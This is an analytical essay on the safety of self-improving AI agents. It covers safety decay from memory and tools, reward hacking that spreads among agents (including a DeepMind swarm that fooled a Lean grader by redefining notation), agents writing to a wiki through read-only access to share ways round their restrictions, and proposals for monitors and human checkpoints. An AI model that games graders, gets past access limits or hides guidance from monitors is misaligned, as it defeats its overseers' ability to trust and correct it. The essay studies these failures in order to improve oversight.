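An agent can save a program it writes and use it again, but code that is safe for the first job may be unsafe for the next. In one of 25 tests, an agent first has to unpack an ordinary archive of files and may write a tool to do it. Later it has to unpack another archive, which might contain a file designed to overwrite part of the operating system. Across eight models, the agents handled the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o.

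In roughly half the failures, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Inspecting each tool when an agent creates it would therefore miss many problems. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient.

The tests show how one insecure program can become a permanent part of an agent's toolkit. The 65.5% does not measure safety decay, because Shao and colleagues give no comparable rate for agents that wrote fresh code for the second job, and language models often write insecure code anyway.

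Agents also collect tools from the internet. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. When told to assess the project's safety first, it refused 69% of the time, which would still let almost a third through.

### Workflow

AFlow automatically searches for better ways to organise a model's work. Shao and colleagues started it with a single step, in which Qwen2.5-72B writes an answer, and let it revise the procedure for 20 rounds. In the best workflow it found, the model writes three answers and picks one. This workflow raised the model's score on programming problems from 81.6% to 93.3%. It also reduced the rate at which the model refused to write malware from 36.3% to 5.6%, while the rate of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

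The model's own tendency to refuse may have changed very little. If each of three independent attempts had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 4.8% of the time (0.363³). That is close to the measured 5.6%, though the match may be partly luck. The researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers vary little, so the attempts may not have been independent. Either way, testing the model alone would not show how the whole system behaves.

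### How much the repairs restored

| What changed | System | Measurement | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 7 billion weights | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Weights | SEAgent | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | No repair reported |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Agents using eight models | Unsafe handling of a second job | No comparison | 65.5% | No repair tested |
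| Workflow | AFlow | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The researchers gave the Absolute Zero model a short round of extra training on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety, which recovered 72% of the loss. For SE-Agent, they added an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently. This recovered 28% of the lost refusals and did not reduce the agent's success on software problems. For AFlow, they told the model to avoid unsafe solutions when choosing between its answers, which recovered 24%.

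These were early attempts, and a determined developer could probably do better. But none shows a closed-loop system restoring its own safety, because people designed them all, and the AFlow repair required someone to find the step causing trouble.

The figures also don't show whether a repair lasts once learning resumes. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on this. It is easier to show that a harmful action was blocked than that its cause was removed. For example, if an agent has copied a bad lesson from its memory into a workflow and then into a tool, deleting the original memory leaves both copies in place.

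### Less safe after harmless experience

Shao and colleagues' memory results left some doubt about whether the memories were responsible. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more carefully with seven models. The agents built up memories from harmless web and household tasks while their weights stayed fixed. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests.

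The rate of unsafe behaviour rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On one test of web agents, it went from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude remained safer, but both rates rose by about 35% relative to their starting values.

A longer prompt can itself change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In the version of the web test where agents learned as they went along, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests at the start, 38% with the extra instructions and 51% with the memories. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase.

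The memories contained guidance on how to carry out tasks but rarely on when to refuse them. For example, instructions for lighting something in a kitchen are harmless in ordinary use, but an agent can also follow them when somebody asks it to start a fire. More general habits, such as opening a container and putting an object inside, also made agents more likely to act. Agents became less safe as they retrieved more memories.

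Zhao and colleagues also found that some agents went from safe to unsafe because they learned the correct command format from their memories, having previously got it wrong. This accounted for between 18% and 39% of the safe-to-unsafe cases in household tasks, depending on the model. Those agents had been safe only because they were incompetent. The same will be true of other weak systems, so developers who measure only harmful outcomes may mistake a lack of ability for good behaviour.

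One remedy is to let agents remember refusals as well. When Zhao and colleagues mixed in 50 harmful tasks, the agents' memories of refusing them kept the rate of harmful actions down. But the agents completed fewer harmless tasks, because they had started to refuse those too.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) reported that no benchmark followed an agent's safety over a long period of change. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) have since built one around a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Two copies of the assistant face the same tasks, but only one can rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools. In one example, the evolving copy learns from feedback to give fuller answers and later reveals access details that the recipient doesn't need, while the other copy keeps them private.

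The evolving assistants completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison, but in every comparison they also had safety failures that the unchanged copies avoided. These failure rates don't measure how often failures would occur in ordinary use, because Das and colleagues deliberately searched for tasks on which only the evolving copy would fail. They also found that the assistants' written reasoning often differed before a failure, and that a program monitoring it could prevent unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. Such monitoring would help only as long as the problem remains visible in the reasoning.

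The evidence on memory extends to some large commercial models. *SEABench* includes GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, both more recent than the models in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The evidence on weights comes from open models with at most 70 billion weights, some of which had received little safety training. A frontier developer trains its models more thoroughly for safety and can mix safety examples into later training. The open-model results are good evidence that learning a harmless skill can damage safe behaviour, but we can't use them to predict how quickly this would happen to a model like Composer, which learns from users every few hours.

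### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up bad habits from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that an honest solution can't pass. Most of the 20,111 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and their weights never changed.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Adding that sentence to the lone agents' instructions led 30 of 68 to cheat, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated after Vaid removed it.

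An accepted cheat in the record had a much larger effect. Of the agents who saw one from a teammate, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat influences later agents partly by giving them permission and partly by showing them how to pass the test. A rejected cheat gives no permission but still shows them how. Deleting rejected work from the record might therefore help, though Vaid did not test this.

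Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. A message naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating reduced the cheating rate to 20% when the record did not yet contain a verdict on the cheat. When the record already showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% still cheated after the same message.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share of cheaters to 12%.

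The habit mostly did not carry over to new agents. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat and moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The greater danger is that a developer might use accepted work as training data, which could build the habit into the model's weights. Vaid leaves open whether this would happen.

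Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So a model can resist the influence of seeing a cheat accepted, at least on one kind of task. But Vaid notes that another group found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the scoring system, and the method for exploiting it spread through a shared library of successful work. Some agents hesitated at first, then adopted the method to keep up with the others. Whistleblowers among the agents eventually objected. They had a private channel for reporting problems, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

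### Must an isolated system become unsafe?

The experiments show that safety can decay. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that it must decay in any society of AI agents that continuously self-evolves in complete isolation from human correction. Some of their examples come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Their argument uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

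I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, measured in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who knows Y. Suppose a company has one of two equally likely rules about sharing passwords, and an agent has a note of the right one. The note carries one bit of information about the rule. If the note had a 10% chance of being wrong, it would carry only 0.53 bits. If another agent then copied it with the same risk of error, the copy would carry 0.32 bits.

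Let S be the human safety standard and Aₖ the complete state of the agents after k rounds of learning. Isolation means that the next state depends on S only through the present one. There are two ways to add up what both states together reveal about S, and they must give the same total:

I(S; Aₖ) + I(S; Aₖ₊₁ | Aₖ) = I(S; Aₖ₊₁) + I(S; Aₖ | Aₖ₊₁)

The second term on the left is what the new state reveals to somebody who already knows the old one. Isolation makes this zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so

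I(S; Aₖ₊₁) ≤ I(S; Aₖ)

Mathematicians call this the data processing inequality. A copy of a blurred photograph can't be sharper than the photograph it came from.

But the inequality allows the amount of information to stay the same forever, as it would if every agent copied the password note perfectly. A developer could also lock the safety rules in a file that the agents can't edit and let everything else change. The inequality is also about how much information the agents' state contains about the standard, and an agent may know a rule and still break it. Claude Mythos 5 could identify an attack as harmful and carry it out anyway.

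Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues treat the human standard as a single fixed thing. Nobody can be uncertain about something fixed and known, so its mutual information with anything else is zero. The inequality is useful only if the standard could have been different, as with the two password rules.

Wang and colleagues need a further step to argue that safety falls. In each round, the agents generate N examples and train on them. If a kind of safe behaviour has probability p of appearing in any one example, it will be missing from the whole batch with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 37% for 1,000 examples and a p of one in a thousand. They then assume that when a behaviour and everything close to it are missing, training tends to make that behaviour less likely by at least a fixed proportion, apart from a small error. On this assumption, rare but important behaviour, such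 as refusing an unusual request, would gradually disappear.

This assumption about how neural networks learn is plausible, and the Absolute Zero models behaved much as it predicts, but the mathematics doesn't prove it. Training on one task sometimes strengthens related behaviour, and a developer could include refusals from the original model in every batch. In their corollary, Wang and colleagues claim only that isolated systems "typically" get worse.

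Their measure of safety also counts some harmless changes as failures. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ π(z) log(π(z) / P(z))

where π(z) is the probability that an ideally safe system would produce output z, and P(z) is the agents' actual probability of producing it. The sum grows when the agents rarely produce outputs that the ideal system would. That happens if they start writing malware, but it also happens if they answer every question with the same polite refusal. Harmful behaviour that agents rarely practise should fade as well, by the same reasoning, so the theorem gives no general reason to expect a safe system to become dangerous.

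The proof therefore shows that an isolated system can't recover information about human standards once it has lost all of it, but not that the system must lose it. A saved copy of the original model would preserve the information, because the copy is part of the system's state. Wang and colleagues propose comparing the agents with the original model at intervals and restoring an earlier version if they have drifted too far. They haven't tested this, but a program could do it without any new information from people.

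Wang and colleagues' experiments fit the weaker claim that isolated systems often get worse. Agents based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, learned from each other for 20 rounds, either by updating their weights or by storing summaries of their conversations. Both groups became easier to trick into harmful answers and less accurate on a test of truthfulness. Among the agents that updated their weights, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, so they were already easy to trick at the start. The examples from Moltbook are weaker evidence, because Wang and colleagues picked out individual discussions without measuring how common they were. In one, agents invented a religion called Crustafarianism and others joined in, but they may have been playing along with a joke.

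### Small losses over many generations

A small chance of losing a safety property in each generation can become a large risk over many generations. Suppose each generation keeps the property with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that once lost, the property never returns. It then survives 100 generations with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If a check catches and repairs nine in ten losses, the chance of losing the property falls to 0.001 per generation, and the chance that it survives all 100 rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

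The check makes a large difference, but repairing nine in ten failures is a demanding standard. If the check repaired three in four, the property would survive with probability 0.78, and if it repaired one in four, with probability 0.47. Shao and colleagues' repairs restored between about a quarter and three-quarters of the lost safety. This gives little reason to assume a rate of nine in ten, although the share of safety restored isn't the same as the share of failures a check would catch. A human reviewer might do better.

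The 0.99 is also an illustration. SE-Agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% in three rounds, equivalent to keeping 82% of its refusals each round. But the rate of loss may not be constant. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, safety fell quickly at first and then mostly levelled off, although longer runs showed further decline. None of these studies can provide a realistic fault rate for each of Composer's updates.

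Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Successive generations usually share training methods and data, so whatever preserves a property in one may preserve it in the next. Suppose a training method is equally likely to be sound, in which case it never loses the property, or flawed, in which case it has a 2% chance of losing it in each generation. The average chance of loss in the first generation is still 1%, but the chance that the property survives 100 generations rises from 37% to 57% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰), though it is only 13% for a developer with the flawed method.

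Shared faults also make extra checks less useful. If two independent checks each caught nine failures in ten, together they would catch 99 in 100, and the property would survive with probability 0.99. If both missed the same failures, the second would add nothing. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of a model. If a developer uses one copy to check another, both could therefore make the same mistake.

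The check may also get worse as the system learns. Rewarding agents for work that passes also rewards them for exploiting whatever the check misses, as happened with Composer's broken tool calls. If the check went from repairing nine failures in ten to repairing five in ten, the property's chance of surviving the next 100 generations would fall from 90% to 61%.

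## Can a human checkpoint be defined, and does it work?

In practice the last check is often a person, whose effect is harder to calculate than that of a check assumed to repair nine losses in ten. A law requiring a human checkpoint would have to specify which systems need one, where in the process the person intervenes and what they can stop. Worley listed five problems with his own proposed moratorium, some of which careful drafting would solve. Others are reasons to doubt how much the person adds.

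### Worley's five objections

No system is truly open-loop, because any action a machine takes can affect its later inputs. A heating timer warms the cupboard it sits in, and the warmth slightly changes the speed of its clock. Engineers still call the timer open-loop because the effect is too weak to matter, and a regulator could treat AI the same way. But it is hard to know which effects are weak. In June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were allowed to read the internet during a research task but not to write to it. According to Import AI, they found a way to write to an obscure German wiki through their read access. They left 18,000 posts there, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. The objection that no system is truly open-loop only slightly weakens the definition of a closed loop, but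 it means that regulators have to watch what a system does and can't rely on its design documents.

Two open-loop systems can also form a closed one. Suppose a shop uses one model to write advertisements and another to read the sales figures and write briefs for the next campaign. Once the shop feeds the briefs to the first model, the pair adapts to whatever sells, although nobody has altered either model. Anderson similarly concludes from three recent incidents that a group of agents can lack a safety property that each member has. In one incident, hackers divided a campaign among several agents to get past safeguards. A rule that licensed models one at a time would therefore fail. A rule for whoever connects and runs the models would work better, though it would be hard to apply where the models belong to different companies and nobody runs the whole system.

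Memory makes it harder to say which systems are closed-loop, since an agent with fixed weights can still change through its notes. The LessWrong post *recursive self improvement is three different things* describes a similar effect in the software around a model: better ways of dividing up tasks can make an agent more competent without changing the model. A regulator could cover both by adopting Jiang's test, under which any change that outlasts the episode counts, but the rule would then apply even to a coding agent that saves a note about which tests need a database.

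To exempt such notes, the regulator would have to decide how much a change matters. Worley suggests limiting the amount of feedback an AI may respond to, but even a small amount can have a large effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, one accepted cheat in a shared record led nearly all the agents that saw it to cheat too.

A closed-loop system may also be mistaken for an open-loop one until it is too late to control it, even if no deceit is involved. For example, an agent with its memory switched off but with permission to edit a program could leave a comment in the code explaining how to get past a certain test. The next agent to open the file would read the comment, but an inspector who checked only the memory setting would find nothing wrong. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on the developer's or the agent's own description of the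 system. It is less serious where separate equipment records everything the agent writes, although someone still has to recognise that the comment passes information to later agents.

Worley's remaining objection is that developers will go on improving open-loop systems, and that a person and such a system together close the loop. Suppose the staff of a company that sells a companion chatbot approve every new version, always choosing the one that keeps users talking longest. The company complies fully with the moratorium, and the chatbot still gets steadily better at holding people's attention, whatever that does to them. Better drafting can't solve this, because even if a law makes a company provide a person, it can't make that person exercise the judgement Worley wanted.

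### Where three proposals draw the line

A hypothetical agent proposes changes to the code that will train its successor, tests them and merges them into the version everybody uses. It first rewrites the data-loading routine, which makes training run 1% faster. It then changes the reward so that the successor will score higher on coding problems. Later, one of its changes fails a safety test, and the agent rewrites the test.

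The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, with the improved version then making further improvements. Monday's change hardly counts by this definition. But a hundred such changes, each making training 1% faster, would together make it 2.7 times as fast (1.01¹⁰⁰), so a threshold for single changes would miss most of the gain. Wednesday's change falls outside the definition because rewriting a test doesn't make any system more capable.

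The institute, a non-profit that works on security policy, expects recursive self-improvement to come through many compounding gains rather than one breakthrough. It acknowledges that nobody agrees on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause, and it has set out to identify thresholds with developers, evaluators and governments. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, its director for AI security research, asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. That question is promising for a regulator because an inspector can see who tests and merges the code before anyone knows how capable the successor will be.

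*When AI Starts Building Itself*, an article from the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer* (July 2026), criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for basing their proposals on a model's capabilities without breaking down the loop itself. It sorts systems by how much of the research they do:

1. Ordinary help with research needs no extra limits.
2. Systems that optimise automatically towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs.
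3. Systems that form their own hypotheses and modify their own structure get restricted resources and compulsory outside testing.
4. Systems that do most of the research need a special licence and continuous auditing.
5. Full recursive self-improvement may not, in principle, go ahead unsupervised, and every experiment needs the strictest safeguards and a joint international assessment.

The agent in the example works at the second level on Monday and at the third on Tuesday. Anyone licensing the agent as a whole would therefore have to assume the highest level it might reach. The article's four "gates" work better here because they apply to what a system does. A capability gate limits what the system may modify by itself, and a resource gate controls its access to critical resources. An evaluation gate separates the stages of the work so that no single system can close the loop, which means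 the agent would not control Wednesday's test. A deployment gate requires human approval of every major change, which is again vague, since someone has to decide which changes are major.

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) contains the most detailed of the three proposals. The research agent would work in a sealed environment and could act only through a gateway, ordinary software that records every action and can stop any of them. Because the gateway keeps the record, the agent couldn't hide what it had done or run a different change from the one it proposed. A copy of the record would stay outside the company.

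Before a project began, researchers would sort the actions they expected into risk tiers. Monday's change to speed up data loading would probably count as routine and go ahead as soon as a monitoring model from the same company had checked it. The agent would need a written case and human approval to change the training process for the next model or the tests that will judge it, so it would have to stop on Tuesday and again on Wednesday. Creating a successor would always require human approval.

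Ginns and colleagues recognise that a monitor from the same company as the agent might share its blind spots or collude with it. They therefore add a second monitor from a different AI company, which would have to approve everything non-routine and would report to an external panel. Any monitor could freeze the work, and only a person on that panel could let it resume.

| The agent's change | Institute's definition | Five levels and four gates | Gateway and two monitors |
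|---|---|---|---|
| Faster data loading | Counts only if such gains add up | Isolation and logs | Goes ahead after an automatic check |
| New reward for the successor | Counts if the successor is meaningfully more capable and continues the work | Restricted resources, outside testing and, if the change is major, human approval | Human approval of a written case |
| Rewritten safety test | Falls outside, since it adds no capability | Someone or something other than the agent must control the test | Human approval of a written case |
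| Training the successor | Counts once the successor makes further improvements | Human approval before any major deployment | Human approval every time |

The tiers depend on people foreseeing what the agent will do and how much it matters. Even Monday's change might not be routine, because altering the order in which a model sees its training data can alter what it learns. The second monitor also requires a company to let a competitor's model watch its most secret research, and Ginns and colleagues concede that this assumes a willing company or a law requiring it. They tried their design on five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems had done in real experiments, and judged that it would stop three of them before they took effect. The exercise was reasonable, but they were assessing their own design and did so only on paper.

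A definition that depends on whether any person takes part is weaker than these proposals. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI research so fully automated that it needs no human intervention. This is clear enough as a description, but as a legal test it would let a company comply by hiring one engineer to click "approve" without reviewing the work.

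### What the person at the checkpoint adds

Suppose a conscientious engineer has to decide about Tuesday's new reward, and the agent supplies a summary, good test results and a recommendation. People tend to follow an automatic recommendation even when other evidence in front of them contradicts it, and to overlook problems that the machine hasn't flagged. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of research on it, found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

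In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%.

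A reviewer helps only when the automatic check is wrong. In the calculation of how small losses compound over 100 generations, a check had to repair nine in ten of them, but even the best of these radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors. They were reading images, though, and reviewers of AI systems may do better or worse.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argues that people can't do what most of these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and shifting the blame to the official nominally in charge. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should review both before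 the agency adopts the algorithm.

Later research supports a somewhat larger role for people. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But the combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. A human checkpoint should therefore be most useful for questions that people still answer better than the system does. These may include whether a reward serves its purpose, but probably not whether a bracket is misplaced.

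The European Union's AI Act addresses part of Green's complaint. Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely with a button or similar control. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

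Article 14 doesn't require evidence that overseers catch errors, and if Parasuraman and Manzey are right, making them aware of automation bias won't remove it. The Act also doesn't restrict most closed loops. A high-risk system may keep learning after its release without a new assessment if the company specified the changes in advance. Research and development before a product reaches the market is exempt, so Article 14 might never apply to an agent that rewrites its successor's reward inside a company.

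### More code than people can read

Even an unbiased reviewer needs time. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude now writes most of it. The company cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in useful work, but a reviewer still has to read them. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' changes in 2024, reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take an eight-hour day.

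Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that reviewers skim proposed changes. The company responded with an automated reviewer, though a person still has to approve each change. A team of agents looks for bugs in parallel, checks them to remove false alarms and ranks the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Before the reviewer was introduced, 16% of proposed changes at Anthropic received substantive comments, and by March 54% did. In one case it flagged a single changed line that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. Engineers usually approve that kind of change without close review, and its author admitted that they wouldn't have caught the fault alone.

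Anthropic also tested automated review retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so automated review evidently finds some that people don't. But the test isn't a fair comparison of the two, because it leaves out every bug that engineers caught before it could cause an incident.

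Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as incorrect. This rate would be low if the findings were good, as the authentication bug suggests, but also if automation bias led engineers to accept nearly everything. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the agents and the engineer both missed.

Other companies have met the same bottleneck. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that engineers at Wang's software company, Assembled, felt much faster with coding agents but merged only slightly more changes. The median wait for a first review had risen from 3.5 hours to more than 16. Assembled then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes by itself, which removes the human checkpoint from part of the work. Anthropic has not gone that far, but its staff can still lose track of changes. Cat, an employee, told the technology publisher O'Reilly that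 a colleague's Claude had merged a change and she found out only when her own Claude noticed it.

Users are also letting agents run for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's unbroken stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. New users let the agent act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step (a human in the loop) to watching and stepping in (a human on the loop). That may be a sensible use of their attention, but it works only if they notice when something goes wrong.

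### A conference without organisers

When Google DeepMind simulated a mathematics conference with 100 AI agents, a way of cheating spread through their shared library. Some agents noticed, but no human was there to hear about it. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026) describes the experiment. The agents, which all ran on the same weights according to tbreak, had to collaborate on proofs of 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The instructions forbade cheating, but the library automatically took in every proof that the grading program accepted.

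The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then an agent called prover-theta found a gap in the grader. The grader blocked four of Lean's commands but not local notation, which lets a user redefine symbols, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. This is like proving that 2 + 2 = 5 by first defining "5" to mean four. The conjecture looked the same on the page, so the grader accepted the proof. Within 27 minutes, prover-theta and the agents that copied it had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

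The loop ran through the shared library, messages and the agents' own memories, with no weight updates during the run. Prover-theta had saved the trick in its memory for future runs. Fourteen agents cheated, five of them after first refusing. One of those five decided that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff" after watching other agents submit fake proofs without consequence. The competition also favoured cheating, because the first accepted answer removed a problem from the pool. Sixty-two agents never noticed the cheating and kept working until no problems were left.

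The other 24 agents objected. One of them, prover-beta, examined the library, told other agents that the proofs were fake, and went on strike. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the trick worked but declined to use it. It sent the organisers a bug report naming the method, but nobody read the report until the run was over.

Reading the reports promptly might not have saved the contest. Prover-rho wrote in its public warning that the agents had already solved every problem by cheating. An alarm triggered by faster solving would not have helped much either, because the rate only about doubled, from one solution every 92 seconds to one every 48. A person could still have thrown out the fake results and kept the method away from later runs. But to stop the cheating from spreading, someone would have had to examine the first fake proof before other agents could see it. The experiments in *Causal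 Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* support this, because about a third of the agents that saw a cheat copied it even though an AI reviewer had rejected it.

Paglieri and colleagues blame the lack of enforcement. Honest agents couldn't dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the cheat that submitted it. They propose giving agents these powers, along with channels that people can audit, because patches to the grader come only after each trick has been used. Cutting off communication would have slowed the cheating, but it would also have prevented the objectors from finding it. It is unclear whether agents would use these powers well, since a cheat could also accuse an honest rival.

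Ginns and colleagues' freeze avoids some of this trouble. A monitor that detected the fake proofs could have stopped the run in seconds. The run would have stayed stopped until a person had investigated, so that person wouldn't have needed to keep up with the agents. But the monitor would have had to recognise that the proofs were fake, which the grader had failed to do.

### Approving actions, updates and new models

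Given these objections, requiring a human to approve every action doesn't work. An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 2,880 actions in an eight-hour day, and reviewing each for one minute would take 48 hours. The reviewer will skim the requests and, because of automation bias, defer to the agent. Approval can still work for a short list of actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending confidential files outside the company, if the requests are rare enough for each to get real attention. The list will have gaps, though, for the same reason that engineers can't write down every harmful result in advance.

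Approving each update is more practical, depending on what changes. Cursor produces a new version of Composer about every five hours, so staff working in shifts could examine each one. But they can't read the weights, and any single version will look much like the one before. They would have to compare each version with the original model and follow trends over weeks, which is how Cursor caught Composer asking questions to avoid making edits.

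Memory updates are far more numerous, and most are trivial. The best point for human review is probably where one agent's notes enter the store that other agents share, because that is how a bad lesson spreads. Even there, people could review only a sample and whatever the monitors flagged. A person should approve every update to the tests, because an agent that can change its own tests can make all the other checks worthless.

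Human approval of each new model is the most workable checkpoint. Ginns and colleagues observe that oversight in nuclear power, aviation and finance has always rested on the assumption that people can understand the work, keep up with it and hold someone responsible. Approval of new models comes closest to meeting those conditions because few models appear in a year, outsiders can test each one, and a named person can refuse to approve it. A developer would also find it harder to hide a training run that occupies thousands of chips than a comment in a file.

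This checkpoint still has gaps. A model may learn bad habits through its memory soon after it is approved. Approvers can catch only the problems their tests reveal, and tests reveal little if the model recognises them. The company may also press approvers to approve the model, so it is important that someone outside the company can refuse approval.

The checkpoint also depends on new models remaining rare. Reviewers have about three months to examine each model if a developer trains one every quarter, but if automated research produced one every week, they would have seven days and would soon skim, as code reviewers do now. A waiting period like the 14 days Anthropic is trying would preserve some review time.

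## How far has the loop closed at AI companies, and how fast could it run?

A developer that finds a fault in one model can usually correct it in the next, if it finds the fault in time. If noticing a fault and working out a repair takes 60 days, a company that trains a new model every 90 days will have the repair ready for the next one. If automated research produced a new model every week, eight successors would inherit the fault before the repair was ready, and one of them might be capable enough to prevent it. A faster outermost loop therefore makes the opponents' fourth premise, that a fault may become impossible to correct before anyone sees it, more likely to hold.

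### What the companies measure

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company introduced Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines that reach its production software. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. But the share measures who typed the code, so Claude gets credit for every line even if an engineer spent a morning explaining the change, testing the result and sending it back twice.

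A newer measure covers whole tasks. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude assessed AI's contribution to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale proposed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

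Such a steep rise is probably real, even though one Claude model was rating the work of others. But the index doesn't show how much time Claude saves, or whether the tasks it leads are the important ones. A person still supervises those tasks, but only lightly. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer look, and human reviewers see about 50 of them.

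OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of them long enough to keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. The company's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long the agents run, not what they discover. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total.

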